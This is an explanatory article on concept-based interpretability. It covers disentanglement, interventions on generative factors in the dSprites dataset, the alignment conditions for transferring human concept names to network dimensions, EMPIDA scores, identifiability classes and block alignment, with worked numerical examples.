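# Matching learned representations to human-interpretable factors: disentanglement, name transfer and the guarantees of alignment

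## Factors, representations and concepts

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and computes its answer from that list. The list is the network's *representation* of the input, and each entry is a *dimension*. Ordinary training makes the numbers useful for a task, but it does not make any single number match a property that people recognise, such as an object's size or colour. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make such systems understandable, want that match. Many older methods explain a decision by highlighting the pixels that mattered most. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) give the example of a photograph of a red sports car, where the highlighted pixels fit "it is a car", "it is red" and "it is sporty" equally well. An explanation in named properties would distinguish between these. Parisini,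 Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, still count matching such properties to learned representations among the central challenges of interpretable AI.

Suppose the explanation attached to a classifier lists dimension 3 as the main reason for a decision. Someone on the team has noticed that dimension 3 takes high values for large objects and wants to label it "size". The label would imply both that dimension 3 drove the decision and that it means what a reader will take "size" to mean, and either of these can be false while the other is true.

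A toy dataset makes the second claim easy to examine. Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) built *dSprites* as what they call a unit test for methods that try to recover the properties behind an image. Each picture is 64 by 64 pixels and shows one white shape on a black background. A program drew the pictures from a short list of settings:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Shape | 3 (square, ellipse, heart) |
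| Size | 6, evenly spaced from half scale to full scale |
| Rotation | 40 |
| Horizontal position | 32 |
| Vertical position | 32 |

Every combination of settings occurs exactly once in dSprites, so the dataset has 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images. Colour is formally a sixth setting, but its only value is white, so nobody could learn from dSprites whether a dimension should be called "colour".

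The settings are the *generative factors*, written G: properties of the world that help cause the input. The input itself, here the image, is X, and the representation that the network computes from it is M. Someone who wants to call dimension 3 "size" cares about the route from G to M, and the pixels in between are only a means. Marconato and colleagues therefore define a map α that skips over them:

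$$p_\theta(M \mid G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(X \mid G)}\big[\,p_\theta(M \mid x)\,\big]$$

α maps each setting of the factors to a distribution over representations. The distribution comes from feeding the network (with trained parameters θ) the inputs that those factor values can produce and averaging the results. In dSprites, each setting produces exactly one image, so there is nothing to average, and α amounts to drawing the sprite and running the network on it. With photographs, many different pictures can share the same shape, size and position, and the network may represent each with slightly different numbers, which makes α noisy. Some networks add more noise because they output a distribution over values for each dimension instead of a single value.

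### Interventions and common causes

In dSprites, we can find out what dimension 3 responds to by comparing its values on large and small sprites. In most other collections, this kind of comparison can be badly misleading, as a small invented example shows.

Suppose two illustrators each draw half of a new set of sprites, choosing shape and size independently. The first draws hearts 90 per cent of the time and large sprites 90 per cent of the time, while for the second both rates are 10 per cent. Suppose also that dimension 3 detects only hearts, with a value of 1 for a heart and 0 for any other shape. Hearts make up 82 per cent of the large sprites and 18 per cent of the small ones, so dimension 3 averages 0.82 on large sprites and 0.18 on small ones. Anyone naming it from those averages would call it "size".

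An *intervention* exposes the mistake. It sets a factor to a chosen value by force, which cuts the factor loose from its usual causes and leaves the rest of the process to run as before. The notation is do(size ← large). Here it means redrawing every sprite at the large size, whoever drew it. Half of the sprites are hearts, as they always were, so dimension 3 averages 0.5. Redraw them all small and it still averages 0.5:

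$$\mathbb{E}[M_3 \mid \text{size} = \text{large}] = 0.82 \qquad \mathbb{E}[M_3 \mid do(\text{size} \leftarrow \text{large})] = 0.5$$

Size and shape are correlated in this collection because they share a cause, the illustrator. Neither affects the other. *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* (Suter, Miladinović and colleagues, 2018) bases its account on this arrangement, in which common causes C may influence the factors, the factors produce the input, and no factor influences another. Its example is a robot that handles 3D-printed objects, where the printer can make certain shapes only in certain colours. Colour and shape are therefore correlated in everything the robot has seen, but someone could still repaint an object without changing its shape.

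Factors are often correlated in real data. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager et al., 2020) gives the example of foot length and body height, which rise together partly because age and sex affect both. People can easily imagine someone's feet growing while their height stays the same, but a network trained only on the correlated data may represent the two as a single "size".

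Their experiments suggest that the worry is practical. They trained 4,260 models, many of them on synthetic image sets in which they had deliberately correlated two factors. In one set, they correlated object size with viewing angle. They trained 180 models on the most strongly correlated version and examined the one that scored best on a common measure of separation. Two of its dimensions still each mixed size with viewing angle. Calling either of them "size" would mislead when a large object appeared at an unusual angle.

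dSprites has no common cause at work, since every combination appears once. Suter and colleagues prove that without common causes, picking out the large sprites gives the same answer as forcing sprites to be large. That makes dSprites convenient and rather kind to the methods people test on it. Reddy, Godfrey L and Balasubramanian (2021), in *On Causally Disentangled Representations*, observe that the usual image benchmarks in this area share the feature: their makers assumed independent factors from the start. A clean match on dSprites is therefore weak evidence about photographs.

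Whether two factors can change separately is a fact about the world, and a given dataset may not be enough to establish it. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of pictures of cows, which mostly stand on grass, and camels, which mostly stand on sand. A few pictures of cows on sand, which are unlikely but possible, give a learner some evidence that animal and background can vary separately, but without any such pictures it has none. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about text. If sentiment and topic always shift together in the available examples, no analysis of those examples can tell whether a feature represents one or the other. The robot has the same problem if the printer never makes a red cube, and someone would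 have to paint one to provide the missing evidence.

### Two senses of "disentangled"

Researchers use the word *disentangled* for two different things, often in the same paragraph.

Factors are disentangled if forcing some of them to new values leaves the others unchanged. This is a property of the world and doesn't involve a network. The sprite factors are disentangled in this sense. According to Träuble and colleagues, so are foot length and body height, even though they are correlated. Factors that cause one another are not disentangled and need separate treatment.

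A representation is disentangled if each dimension depends on at most one factor. If we hold that factor fixed and force the others to any values, the dimension does not change. This is a property of α, and so of a particular trained network. The factors in the world can be perfectly disentangled even when the network mixes them, as in the earlier model with two mixed dimensions.

The second sense allows several dimensions to share a factor. Suter and colleagues mention angles, which a network may naturally store as a sine and a cosine. Two dimensions would then carry the rotation of a sprite, and each would still depend on rotation alone. Roth and colleagues define disentanglement more strictly, as a one-to-one correspondence between factors and dimensions, which rules out the sine and cosine. The looser definition seems enough for naming, because a person can trace both dimensions back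 to rotation.

Partial dependence is harder to spot than the definitions suggest. Suter and colleagues trained five kinds of network on dSprites, each with ten dimensions, and looked closely at one dimension that tracked size. On average, its value rose almost in a straight line with the size of the sprite. Two existing scores, which measure how much information a dimension holds about each factor, placed it in the top 18 per cent and the top 33 per cent. But when the researchers held size fixed, moving or turning the sprite shifted the dimension's value markedly. On their own score, which measures the worst such shift, the dimension fell into the bottom 4 per cent. The other scores did not detect this because the influence of each other factor was noisy on its own, and some of the effect came from several factors acting together. The name "size" therefore describes this dimension well on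 average but would still mislead a reader about particular images.

### Human concepts

A person's *human concepts*, written H, are the properties that they recognise and have a name for. These differ between people. Marconato and colleagues note that "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor and gibberish to the patient. Some generative factors match none of a given person's concepts, such as wavelengths of light that a colour-blind viewer cannot tell apart, an example in the journal version of the paper. The names in an explanation have to connect with H, since the reader will use H to understand them. But a dataset can list the generative factors, G, and not the concepts in someone's head. *GlanceNets* (2022), an earlier paper by Marconato, Passerini and Teso, therefore assumes that people already grasp some of the factors, and that those can serve as a proxy for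 the user's own concepts. Much later work relies on this assumption. It is hard to dispute for the size and position of a sprite, but it is a guess for a medical scan, and the factors only stand in for H until somebody tests the names on the people who will read them.

A representation is *aligned* if the names of factors or concepts can be transferred to its dimensions. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) uses "alignment" for the process of matching a model's concepts to human ones. The word can also mean the alignment of AI with human values, or agreement with human judgments of how similar two things are, as in MPI CBS's *When AI "thinks" like us* (2025), but neither is meant here.

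### Two places to look for concepts

The other claim in the label, that dimension 3 drove the decision, depends on how the explanation came about. There are two main arrangements.

A *concept-based model* predicts only through dimensions that its designers intend to be interpretable. In the simplest design the last step is a weighted sum, which Marconato and colleagues write in *GlanceNets* roughly as

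$$s_y(x) = \sum_j w_{yj}\, m_j(x)$$

where s is the score for class y, m is the value of dimension j on the input, and w is the weight of that dimension for the class. If dimension 3 has the value 0.8 on some image and its weight is 2.5, it adds 2.0 to the score. The explanation is the list of values and weights. Nothing else enters the score, so the list accounts for it completely, and a reader with a pencil could redo the sum. The model may hold further, uninterpretable dimensions for other jobs such as rebuilding the image, provided that they stay out of the prediction.

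Designers often give the dimensions meaning by training on labelled concepts, where each image comes with a class and a record of which properties are present. Looser variants, described in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026), keep a whole vector for each concept and reduce it to one number for display. The predictor receives the vector, which can hold more information than the number, so a reader who sees only "size: 0.8" may not see everything that went into the decision.

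A *post-hoc explainer* extracts concepts from a network that has already been trained, without requiring the network's representation to be interpretable. TCAV, from 2018, is a well-known example. The user picks a layer and supplies examples with and without some property, such as large and small sprites. TCAV finds the direction in that layer that best separates the two groups, then measures how sensitive a class score is to movement along that direction. Other explainers need no labels. They compress the layer into a few components, and people name each component after looking at the images that activate it. In both cases, names are matched to the extracted concepts, and the network's original dimensions can remain entangled.

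Post-hoc explainers work on networks that people actually use, which is a large advantage. The cost is a problem of *faithfulness*: the explanation may not agree with what the network computes. Kůr and colleagues put a bound on the gap for explainers that can rebuild the layer from the extracted concepts. Run the rest of the network on the rebuilt layer and compare its outputs with the original ones. The typical difference is at most

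$$\text{difference in outputs} \;\le\; L \times \text{error in rebuilding the layer}$$

where L is a limit on how sharply the rest of the network can react to a change in the layer. If L is large the bound is of little use, since a tiny rebuilding error could still go with a big change in the output.

Even a perfect result here would support only the claim about what drove the decision. An explainer that copies the layer unchanged reconstructs it without error, but the team still has no name for dimension 3.

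## When a dimension may take a factor's name

The team could look for a name for dimension 3 with an experiment that *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* describes as a game of *name transfer*. The player has one knob for each generative factor and a display showing the current value of every dimension. Turning a knob intervenes on its factor. In the basic version, the factors are disentangled in the world, so turning one knob doesn't turn another. If the size knob changes dimension 3 in a way the player can follow, and no other knob changes it, the player labels dimension 3 "size".

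Nobody has such knobs for most photographs. Teams usually collect images with known properties, run the network on them and look for dimensions that match the annotations. When the properties are correlated, this method has the same problem as the two illustrators. In their published replies to the reviewers of *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso call the game "purely hypothetical". They use it as a standard and do not expect people to play it in full. Unless the game would succeed, they argue, nobody can guarantee that every name refers to the same thing for the person and the machine. Alignment is the mathematical property that is supposed to make the game succeed.

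One reviewer objected that researchers usually have no access to a person's concepts, so they cannot check whether a representation is aligned with them. The objection seems right, and the basic definition avoids the problem only by assuming, as Marconato and colleagues had in *GlanceNets*, that the player understands some of the generative factors. The same definition also applies to alignment between human concepts and those from a post-hoc explainer, provided that somebody can measure both.

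### The definition

Suppose the player understands the factors in a set I, and the designers want the dimensions in a set J to be interpretable. The representation is aligned if we can write every dimension j in J as

$$M_j = \mu_j\big(G_{\pi(j)},\, N_j\big)$$

and the pieces π and μ meet two conditions.

π is a lookup table. It takes the number of a dimension and returns the number of the factor that the dimension tracks, so if size is factor 1 and dimension 3 tracks size, then π(3) = 1. N_j is random noise, independent of the factors and of the noise in the other dimensions. The function μ_j turns the factor's value and the noise into the number on the display.

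Condition D1 forbids a dimension from mixing factors. While the factor G_π(j) is held fixed, forcing the other factors to different values must not change M_j (or, with noise, its distribution). This includes factors outside I, because a dimension that blends size with a property that has no name is no easier to name than one that blends size with colour. D1 also requires π to be *surjective*, so every factor in I must have at least one dimension that tracks it.

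Condition D2 asks for a simple relationship between the factor and its dimension. The average of M_j over the noise must either always rise as the factor rises or always fall:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mu_j(g', N_j)\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[\mu_j(g, N_j)\big] \quad \text{for all } g' > g$$

or the same with the inequality reversed throughout. Reordering the factors, changing their units and flipping their signs all pass, and so do curved functions such as a logarithm. The inequality is strict, so a dimension that never moves fails.

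Three invented dimensions show what the conditions allow. Take a set of coloured sprites with a size s between 0 and 1 and a hue h between 0 and 1, running along a strip of colours from red to blue. Here are the readings for three sprites:

| Dimension | Small red sprite (s = 0.2, h = 0.1) | Large red sprite (s = 0.8, h = 0.1) | Small blue sprite (s = 0.2, h = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2s + 1 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
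| (s − 0.5)² | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.6s + 0.4h | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The dimension 2s + 1, where s is size, rises steadily with size and does not depend on hue. It can take the name "size", although a reader would need to learn its units.

The dimension (s − 0.5)² also ignores hue, so it satisfies D1 and is perfectly disentangled. But as a player turns the size knob from one end to the other, the reading falls from 0.25 to 0 and then rises back to 0.25. A reading of 0.09 could come from a small sprite or a large one, so an accurate name for this dimension would be "distance from medium size" rather than "size".

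When the dimension equals 0.6s + 0.4h, increasing a sprite's size always raises the value if hue is fixed. But changing the hue also changes the value, so a large red sprite and a small blue one can both give 0.52, and that value alone doesn't show which sprite the network received.

D2 excludes not only dimensions that lose information, such as (s − 0.5)², but also some that keep all of it. For example, a dimension could swap the two halves of the size range by adding 0.5 to every size below 0.5 and subtracting 0.5 from the rest. It would still depend on only one factor, and each size would have its own reading, so a lookup table would recover the size exactly. But a person without the table would take a reading of 0.9 to mean a large sprite when its size is 0.4, and a reading of 0.1 to mean a tiny one when its size is 0.6. The player would be unable to anticipate how the dimension moves.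 *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* mentions an arbitrary shuffling of the number line as an extreme case of this kind.

D2 is rather lenient in another respect, because it constrains the order of the readings but not their spacing. The dimension s²⁰ satisfies D2, but it reads about 0.000001 at s = 0.5, about 0.01 at s = 0.8, and 1 at s = 1. On most displays, the player would see no change over the first four fifths of the knob's travel. The article presents monotonicity as a conservative guarantee that a person could carry out name transfer. That seems too strong for a case like this, though the article adds that a particular application may need a tighter condition.

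### Measuring what the other knobs do

D1 is a yes-or-no condition, but real networks come close to it or miss it by some distance. *Post-interventional disagreement*, or PIDA, measures the distance. Suter and colleagues introduced it, and their score for the worst shift in a dimension, the one that exposed the flawed size dimension on dSprites, is a normalised form of it. For a factor G_i and a dimension M_j it compares two interventions:

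$$\mathrm{PIDA}(G_i, M_j \mid g_i, g_{-i}) = d\Big(p\big(M_j \mid do(G_i \leftarrow g_i)\big),\; p\big(M_j \mid do(G_i \leftarrow g_i,\, G_{-i} \leftarrow g_{-i})\big)\Big)$$

The first intervention sets factor i to a value and lets the other factors, G₋ᵢ, vary as they normally do. The second sets factor i to the same value and also sets G₋ᵢ to values we choose. The function d measures how far apart the resulting distributions of M_j are. If M_j depends only on factor i, setting G₋ᵢ makes no difference and PIDA is zero.

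Suppose the dimension is again 0.6s + 0.4h, with hue spread evenly over its range and independent of size, and let d be the difference between the averages. If we force size to s and leave hue alone, the dimension averages 0.6s + 0.2. If we also force hue to 1, it equals 0.6s + 0.4. The disagreement is 0.2, and no other hue gives a bigger one.

EMPIDA, the *expected maximal* version, takes the worst case over the other factors and then averages over the values of the factor itself:

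$$\mathrm{EMPIDA}(G_i, M_j) = \mathbb{E}_{g_i}\Big[\max_{g_{-i}} \mathrm{PIDA}(G_i, M_j \mid g_i, g_{-i})\Big]$$

The worst case in the example is 0.2 at every size, so the average is also 0.2. Had we tried to pass the dimension off as "hue" instead, forcing the size to an extreme would have shifted it by 0.3. A representation counts as disentangled when

$$\max_j \min_i \mathrm{EMPIDA}(G_i, M_j) = 0$$

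The inner minimum matches each dimension to the factor that gives it the lowest score, and the outer maximum then takes the highest of these scores as the score for the whole representation. The mixed dimension's lowest score is 0.2, with size, so any representation containing it fails. The dimensions 2s + 1 and (s − 0.5)² both score zero with size.

Suter and colleagues compared averages, as in this example. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* allows d to be any measure of the difference between two distributions, which is useful because averages can hide differences in noise. Suppose a dimension equals the sprite's size plus random noise with an average of zero, and the noise grows stronger as the sprite gets bluer. Changing the hue never changes the average, so comparing averages gives a perfect score. But the dimension would measure size less reliably for blue sprites than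 for red ones, and comparing whole distributions would detect this.

The outer average can also hide rare, large errors when the score is small but not zero. Suppose other factors have no effect on a dimension for 99 per cent of sizes but can shift it by a full unit for the largest 1 per cent. Its EMPIDA with size is only 0.01, the same as for a dimension that other factors can shift by a harmless hundredth of a unit at every size.

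### Proposition 1 and a missing factor

Proposition 1 of *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* states that, with independent noise, D1 holds if and only if the representation is disentangled in the sense just given. The article uses this result to show that alignment is a stronger property than disentanglement. Because disentanglement is then equivalent to D1 alone, it does not guarantee D2, and a dimension that encodes (s − 0.5)² can be perfectly disentangled and still unfit to take the name of s.

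For the first direction of the proof, assume D1. Each dimension then depends on one factor and its own noise, so once we fix that factor, forcing the others doesn't change the dimension's distribution, and EMPIDA is zero. For the other direction, assume that EMPIDA is zero but some dimension depends on at least two factors. Whichever of them we fix, forcing the rest would still change the dimension's distribution, so no choice of factor would make its EMPIDA zero. This contradicts the assumption, so every dimension depends on at most one factor.

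D1 asks for more than that, however. Suppose the player understands two factors, size (G₁) and hue (G₂), and the network reports size twice:

$$M = (G_1,\, G_1)$$

When size is held fixed, changing hue affects neither dimension, so EMPIDA is zero for each and the disentanglement score is perfect. But π(1) = 1 and π(2) = 1, and no dimension tracks hue. π is therefore not surjective, D1 fails as written, and disentanglement does not imply D1. The score does not detect this failure because it matches each dimension to its best factor without checking that every factor is matched to some dimension.

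The journal version of *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, published in November 2023, does not fix this. Like the September preprint, it requires a surjective π and claims the same equivalence, but the proof only rules out mixing. Removing "surjective" from D1 and stating it as a separate condition would be enough to fix the problem, as would adding to the definition of disentanglement that every factor in I must have a dimension.

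Surjectivity alone doesn't rule out assigning a factor to a dimension that carries no information about it. Suppose we replace the second copy of size with a dead dimension that always reads 0, so that M = (G₁, 0), and assign that dimension to hue. Every factor now has an assigned dimension, and the dead dimension stays the same while hue is fixed, so D1 holds. Only the strict inequality in D2 rules out the assignment, because it requires the reading to rise or fall with hue. Surjectivity and the strict inequality are both needed to ensure that each factor the player understands has a dimension that moves with it.

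The gap matters very little for the names themselves. Both dimensions of (G₁, G₁) can correctly be named "size", and the article explicitly permits several dimensions to carry versions of one factor. But the gap limits what an explanation can express, because a model with this representation has no dimension for hue. The article's main conclusion, that disentanglement is insufficient for name transfer, still holds, and the double-size representation adds another reason to the one the article gives.

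### Noise and single readings

The 2022 definition in *GlanceNets* did not include noise. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* adds it because, according to the replies to its reviewers, a learned mapping from inputs to concepts is never exact. The later definition requires only the average to be well behaved, which is a significant concession.

Suppose a factor is 0 or 1 with equal probability, for example whether a sprite has an outline, and the network computes

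$$M = G + N, \qquad N \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, 5^2)$$

The noise has a standard deviation of 5 and no connection with any other factor, so D1 holds. The dimension averages 0 without an outline and 1 with one, so D2 holds too. This representation is aligned. Now give someone a single reading and ask whether the sprite had an outline. The best they can do is to guess "yes" whenever the reading is above 0.5, and they will be right with probability

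$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.5}{5}\right) = \Phi(0.1) \approx 0.54$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A coin would do almost as well.

A player who averages about 270 independent readings at each setting of the knob, and applies the same cut-off of 0.5, can still find the right name, because the two settings can then be told apart 95 per cent of the time. But a person who reads an explanation is looking at one image. If the noise comes from differences between pictures, as it does when many photographs share the same factor values, running the network again on the same picture gives the same misleading number. For a single reading to be right 95 per cent of the time, the standard deviation would have to drop from 5 to about 0.3. Alignment does not require this, so it can justify calling the dimension "outline" even when most statements of the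 form "this sprite has an outline, because the dimension is high" are close to guesses.

What counts as noise also depends on which factors are listed. Suppose the lighting in some photographs shifts the size dimension up and down. If lighting is on the list, this is mixing, and the dimension fails D1 even when the player has no concept of lighting. If lighting is not on the list, its effect is averaged into α and looks like noise, so the same network may pass. By the article's standard, the factors include everything needed to determine the input, so lighting belongs on the list, but real annotations rarely come close to that standard.

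### Factors without an order

D2 compares values of a factor using ">", which is meaningless for some factors, such as shape, because a heart is not greater than a square. Datasets often store shapes as 1, 2 and 3, but someone chose that order for convenience. Suppose a dimension is 0 for squares, 1 for ellipses and 2 for hearts. Of the six possible orders, the dimension is monotonic under only two, (square, ellipse, heart) and its reverse. Whether it passes D2 therefore depends on how the dataset numbers the shapes, even though the network and its outputs are the same in every case.

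Two-valued factors avoid this problem because any two different averages are monotonic, either increasing or decreasing. If shape is split into three yes-or-no questions, with one dimension each for "heart", "square" and "ellipse", each dimension can satisfy the inequality in D2. But the knobs are then no longer separate, because turning "heart" on has to turn "square" off, and the basic game assumed that no knob turns another. The article therefore treats the three dimensions as one group, which requires a different definition.

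Angles have an order only within a single turn, after which they repeat. A network that stores a sprite's angle as a sine and a cosine satisfies D1 but fails D2, because over a full turn the cosine falls from 1 to −1 and rises again, so a value of 0 fits both a quarter turn and three quarters of a turn. The two values together determine the angle exactly, which suggests that the problem is naming them separately.

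### Which way the map runs

The 2022 definition by Marconato and colleagues runs the lookup the other way, from factors to dimensions. Each factor the person understands is assigned a dimension, and the map must be *injective*, meaning that no two factors share a dimension. Fixing a factor must be enough to fix its dimension, and the relationship between them must be monotonic. The notation is inconsistent, because the condition on mixing treats π(i) as the number of a dimension, while the formula for the monotonic part uses π(1) as the number of a factor. The 2023 definition uses π for the number of a factor throughout.

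Each version is one-to-one in a limited sense. In 2022 each factor has a dimension that it shares with no other factor. In 2023 each dimension has exactly one factor, and a factor may have several dimensions. A few small representations show where they agree:

| Representation | 2022 condition on mixing | 2023 condition D1 |
|---|---|---|
| (s, s, h) | Holds, with one copy of size left over | Holds |
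| (s, s) | Fails, hue has no dimension | Fails, hue has no dimension |
| (s, h, 0.6s + 0.4h) | Holds, taken literally | Fails if all three are meant to be interpretable |

The last row shows why the change of direction matters. In the 2022 version, size can be matched to the first dimension and hue to the second, and the condition doesn't restrict the third. Marconato and colleagues clearly did not want that, since they explain in the same passage that users cannot tell what a dimension means when it blends several factors. Starting from the dimensions applies the rule to every number that an explanation might display.

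Neither version requires a full one-to-one correspondence between interpretable dimensions and factors, which is how Roth and colleagues define disentanglement. That correspondence follows only when there are exactly as many interpretable dimensions as factors, because no dimension is then left over to duplicate a factor. An application could relax the monotonic condition under the 2022 version and tighten it under the 2023 version.

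### Alignment and identifiability

Alignment describes one trained network. A team that trains another network on the same images might get a different representation, with the sizes and hues mixed up, and would want to know in advance whether that can happen. A factor is *identifiable* if the data and the stated assumptions settle it, up to some set of changes that nobody can rule out. Researchers sort identifiability results by how large that set is. Three classes matter here:

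| Factors recovered up to | Possible result for size s and hue h | Aligned? |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation and sign | (−h, s) | Always |
| Permutation and element-wise functions | (h³, s²) | If every function is monotonic |
| A linear transformation | (0.6s + 0.4h, 0.4s + 0.6h) | Only if the transformation happens not to mix |

If a result holds up to permutation and sign, the network can only reorder the factors and flip the signs of some of them. Both changes satisfy D1 and D2, so such a result guarantees alignment for ordered factors. It is stronger than name transfer requires, because it also fixes the scale of each dimension.

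The element-wise class, which lets each factor pass through its own linear or nonlinear function, is the closest match to alignment. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* equates the two when the functions are monotonic and no factors are mixed. If a factor varies over an interval and its function is continuous and loses no information, the function must be monotonic, because a continuous function that changed direction would repeat a value. This doesn't hold for factors with discrete levels. For example, six different values can be assigned to the six sizes in dSprites in 720 orders without losing information, but only two of those orders are monotonic.

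Linear identifiability neither implies alignment nor follows from it. The pair in the table loses no information, since we can recover size as 3M₁ − 2M₂, but neither dimension alone can be called "size" or "hue". Conversely, (s³, h) is aligned, but no linear transformation of the factors produces it. In 2022 Marconato and colleagues described identifiability as a stronger condition that entails both disentanglement and alignment. That is true of identifiability up to permutation and sign but false of linear identifiability, so we need to know which class a claim of "identifiability" refers to before we can use it to justify naming dimensions. Even then, the result concerns the generative factors, which may not match a reader's own concepts.

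Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, applied these classes to language models. They generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal activations as a longer list of features with most entries at zero. Most features responded to a single concept, but each concept was spread over many features, and the accuracy of a simple classifier generally levelled off only once it used about ten of them. From such scores, they concluded that the autoencoders recover the concepts up to a linear transformation but not up to permutation and sign.

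The spread would be harmless under the 2023 definition if the ten features were copies, each rising or falling with the concept. But features can also divide a concept between them. A feature that fires only on positive sentences about science depends on subject area as well as sentiment, so it fails D1 if the proposed name is "positive sentiment".

Mueller and colleagues then intervened on the features directly. For each concept, they took the feature that correlated with it best, forced that feature to a high value, and measured the effect on all the concepts at the model's final layer. The target concept usually changed as intended, but so did several unrelated ones, even though the features had scored well on disentanglement. A test that varies the factors and observes the dimensions can't rule out such side effects. It can show that dimension 3 rises when a sprite grows, but it takes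 a separate experiment to find out whether raising dimension 3 would make the network treat the sprite as larger and change nothing else.

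## Concepts that come in groups or cause one another

Alignment, as defined so far, gives every dimension its own name. This is too strict when one concept takes up several dimensions. For example, a network may store a sprite's rotation as a sine and a cosine, and may need three yes-or-no dimensions for its shape. An object's position is the clearest example.

Suppose a person describes a position by counting x steps to the right of some origin and y steps up. The network uses polar coordinates instead, so one dimension holds the distance r from the origin and the other holds the angle θ above the horizontal:

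| Position (x, y) | r | θ |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | 53.1° |
| (4, 4) | 5.66 | 45° |
| (3, 5) | 5.83 | 59.0° |

Moving the object one step right or one step up changes both readings, r and θ. Neither dimension can therefore be called "x" or "y", and both fail D1, the condition against mixing factors. But together the two readings determine x and y exactly, since x = r cos θ and y = r sin θ. The pair can therefore be named "position", even though neither dimension alone can be given a name from the person's list.

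Whether a network mixes concepts depends on whose list of concepts is used. A sailor who thinks in range and bearing could name each dimension of a network that stored position that way, and would find that a network storing x and y mixes the two.

### One name for a block

*Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* covers such cases with *block alignment*. Someone sorts the factors that the player understands into non-overlapping blocks (a *partition*) and does the same for the interpretable dimensions. A lookup table Π then assigns one block of factors to each block of dimensions J′, and we must be able to write

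$$M_{J'} = \mu_{J'}\big(G_{\Pi(J')},\, N_{J'}\big)$$

A block of dimensions may mix the factors in its own block in any way, but it may not depend on factors from another. This takes the place of D1. D2, which asked each dimension to rise or fall steadily with its factor, gives way to two requirements on the map μ. It must be *simulatable*, meaning simple enough for a person to predict the readings from the factors. It must also be *invertible* on average, so that different factor values never share the same average readings:

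$$g \neq g' \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mu_{J'}(g, N_{J'})\big] \neq \mathbb{E}\big[\mu_{J'}(g', N_{J'})\big]$$

For continuous factors, the map and its inverse must be smooth as well.

The new definition resolves some earlier problems. Sine and cosine form one block for rotation, and the three yes-or-no dimensions form another for shape. The definition doesn't use ">", so it no longer matters whether the dataset numbers hearts before squares. The lookup table also no longer has to be surjective, so a network that encodes size twice and leaves out hue can now satisfy the definition.

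The article gives polar coordinates as an example of a block, but they don't quite satisfy its definition. At the origin, r is 0 and every angle describes the same point. The network has to output some angle there, but no choice makes the map smooth, because a tiny step from just right of the origin to just above it changes θ by 90 degrees. This isn't a problem if the origin lies outside the picture, for example at a corner.

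An origin in the middle of the picture causes a worse problem, because the angle jumps from 360° back to 0°. Suppose an object is directly to the right, and noise makes the network output 1° half the time and 359° the other half. Both outputs are nearly correct, but their average is 180°, which is also the average for an object directly to the left, so the map is not invertible on average. Storing the sine and cosine of the angle would avoid this, since nearby angles have nearby sines and cosines.

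### Invertible maps that nobody can follow

A map can be invertible without being simulatable. The article's example is a conformal map of an object's position, which preserves the angles at which small lines cross but may stretch and turn different parts of the picture by different amounts. The article names no particular map, but one example sends the position (x, y) to the readings (x² − y², 2xy), so (3, 4) becomes (−7, 24). Moving one step to the right from (3, 4) changes the readings by 7 and 8, whereas the same step from (1, 1) changes them by 3 and 2. When x and y are positive, the readings determine the position exactly, but few people would look at (−7, 24) and think of (3, 4).

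An ordinary rotation is also conformal, so being conformal isn't what makes this map hard. The article's example of an easy case is to rotate and shift the coordinates and then rescale each one.

An example of the reverse failure is a dimension that is 1 when the object is in the right half of the picture and 0 otherwise. It is very easy to predict from the object's position, but nobody can recover the exact position from it.

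Mathematicians can check whether a map is invertible without considering who will use it, but they can't check simulatability this way. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* acknowledges that simulatability depends on a person's knowledge and cognitive limits. For example, the map above squares the distance from the origin and doubles the angle. Someone who knows this and is comfortable with polar coordinates could probably predict its output fairly well, but not everyone could. The September preprint suggested user studies to test whether people can simulate a map, which is probably the only way to find out.

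The article also says that the factors in a block should be "semantically compatible", and gives the shape of a nose combined with the colour of the sky as an example of a bad block. The preprint called compatibility a psychological matter. After a reviewer asked for a reference, the journal version dropped that claim and explained instead that a user would struggle to work out how such concepts had been mixed. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that compatibility is not a separate check, because we would judge it by asking whether people can simulate the mixture.

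Dropping monotonicity makes the test less strict here. A dimension can encode the six sizes in dSprites in 720 orders, and D2 mechanically rejected all but two. The block version accepts all 720 as invertible, so any further rejection depends on simulatability.

### Who draws the partition

Saying that a representation is block-aligned tells us very little until someone says what the blocks are. Take the earlier pair of dimensions that blend size s and hue h:

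$$M = (0.6s + 0.4h,\;\; 0.4s + 0.6h)$$

When size and hue are in separate blocks, both dimensions break the rule against mixing. If we put size and hue in one block and the two dimensions in another, neither dimension breaks the rule. The map is also invertible, because we can recover both factors from the two dimensions. The only remaining condition for block alignment is that a person can simulate the blend, and the only available name would be "size and hue".

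In the extreme case, one block holds every factor that causes the input. The rule against mixing then requires the dimensions to depend on the factors and noise, which is true of any network.

A network that passes this rule still passes after blocks are merged, so a researcher who picks the partition after seeing the results can keep merging until the network passes. The five factors that vary in dSprites can be partitioned in 52 ways, and ten factors in 115,975. It seems wise to fix the blocks beforehand, according to the names that the explanation needs, because a guarantee about size and hue together doesn't help an explanation that has to mention size separately. Otherwise, the researcher could at least report the finest partition that the network satisfies.

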